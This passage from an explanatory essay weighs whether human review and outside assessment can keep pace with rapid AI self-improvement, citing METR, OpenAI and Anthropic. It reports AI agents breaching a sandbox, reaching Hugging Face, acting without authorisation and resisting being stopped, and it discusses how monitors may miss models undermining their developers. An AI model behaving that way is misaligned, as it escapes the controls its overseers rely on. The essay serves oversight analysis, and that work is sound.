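A certified region remains valid no matter how fast updates arrive, but human review takes time, and the model keeps changing during the review. METR's assessment lasted about 11 weeks. If progress is twice as fast as before, that is equivalent to about 22 weeks at the earlier rate. Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models between August and October, while METR was still working on the assessment.

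Suppose reviewers need six weeks to assess a model and a new one arrives every eight weeks, so they can keep up. If development becomes twice as fast and the developer produces a model every four weeks, 13 arrive in a year and the reviewers finish eight. The developer can then hire more reviewers, hold models back or shorten the reviews. If it keeps the eight-week schedule, each model differs from the last by twice as much, and evidence from earlier models applies less well to the new one.

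Warnings can also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this judgment on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

AI can speed up the checking too, and OpenAI already uses it to monitor models and search for failures. People then have to supervise the AI reviewers, which also change with each generation. This is probably still better than review without AI. In July, though, the agents took more than 30 hours to reach Hugging Face, and agents working ten times as fast would have left people about three hours to respond.

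### How far developers want self-improvement to go

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*). Based on OpenAI's internal results, he expects recursive self-improvement, and he wants developers to show that they meet safety requirements before they scale up further. Until developers share such requirements, he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

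OpenAI's stated position on full autonomy is stricter. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. OpenAI is concerned that research could move faster than people can understand or supervise, leaving them only nominally in charge of AI development.

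The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people understand. Under this industry-wide update gate, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set level, and the levels could rise as confidence grew. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

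Anthropic has moved towards slowing down. In August it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a modest delay for a company making two years' worth of progress in one. It says the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

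Others doubt that a runaway process is under way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers and so exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The essay cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

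Naam's criticism is a good reason not to extend METR's estimate of doubling task lengths to all research. METR limited the estimate to well-specified tasks, so the criticism doesn't refute it. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable figures. Human review would still be a problem if task length grew more slowly, since people already struggled to stop one run in September.

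*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) raises a different doubt, about whether an AI system would choose to improve itself. Even if Salib is right, this has little bearing on Anthropic's acceleration, because people are directing the models to help with the work. Salib also supports careful regulation, since AI could do serious damage without improving itself.

Mediafax's *Șeful cercetării OpenAI avertizează* quotes two critics who accept the danger but distrust the response. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said Pachocki's plan for an automated AI researcher, which would still involve human researchers, is no substitute for regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI agreed with the warnings but said they could look like self-serving hype unless OpenAI explained its reasons in more detail.

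### What a company's own incident reports can establish

A company's report that its model crossed a boundary is strong evidence that the boundary could fail, because companies have little reason to invent such incidents. One real case is enough to disprove a claim that a sandbox always holds. The September report also identified the step that took longest, which a successful test of the monitor alone would not have done.

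Counts of incidents are much harder to interpret. Suppose one company has 50 incidents and detects 60% of them, while another has 200 and detects 10%. The first reports 30 and the second reports 20, so the company with fewer incidents and better monitoring looks worse. Counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that the state describes as a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Neither number gives a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tasks the agents completed without an incident.

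A company's account of its own incident also can't establish that its repairs work. If no failures are detected in the month after new safeguards are added, the safeguards may have prevented failures or missed them, or the models may have done fewer risky tasks while training was paused.

Outside assessors could settle some of this. In November OpenAI gave four organisations, including METR and the evaluation group Apollo Research, access to some of its internal models, data and staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. The assessors can't read internal messages, for example, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

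Apollo has six people and four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If the monitors would miss it, a record with no attempts is weak evidence that none took place. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.
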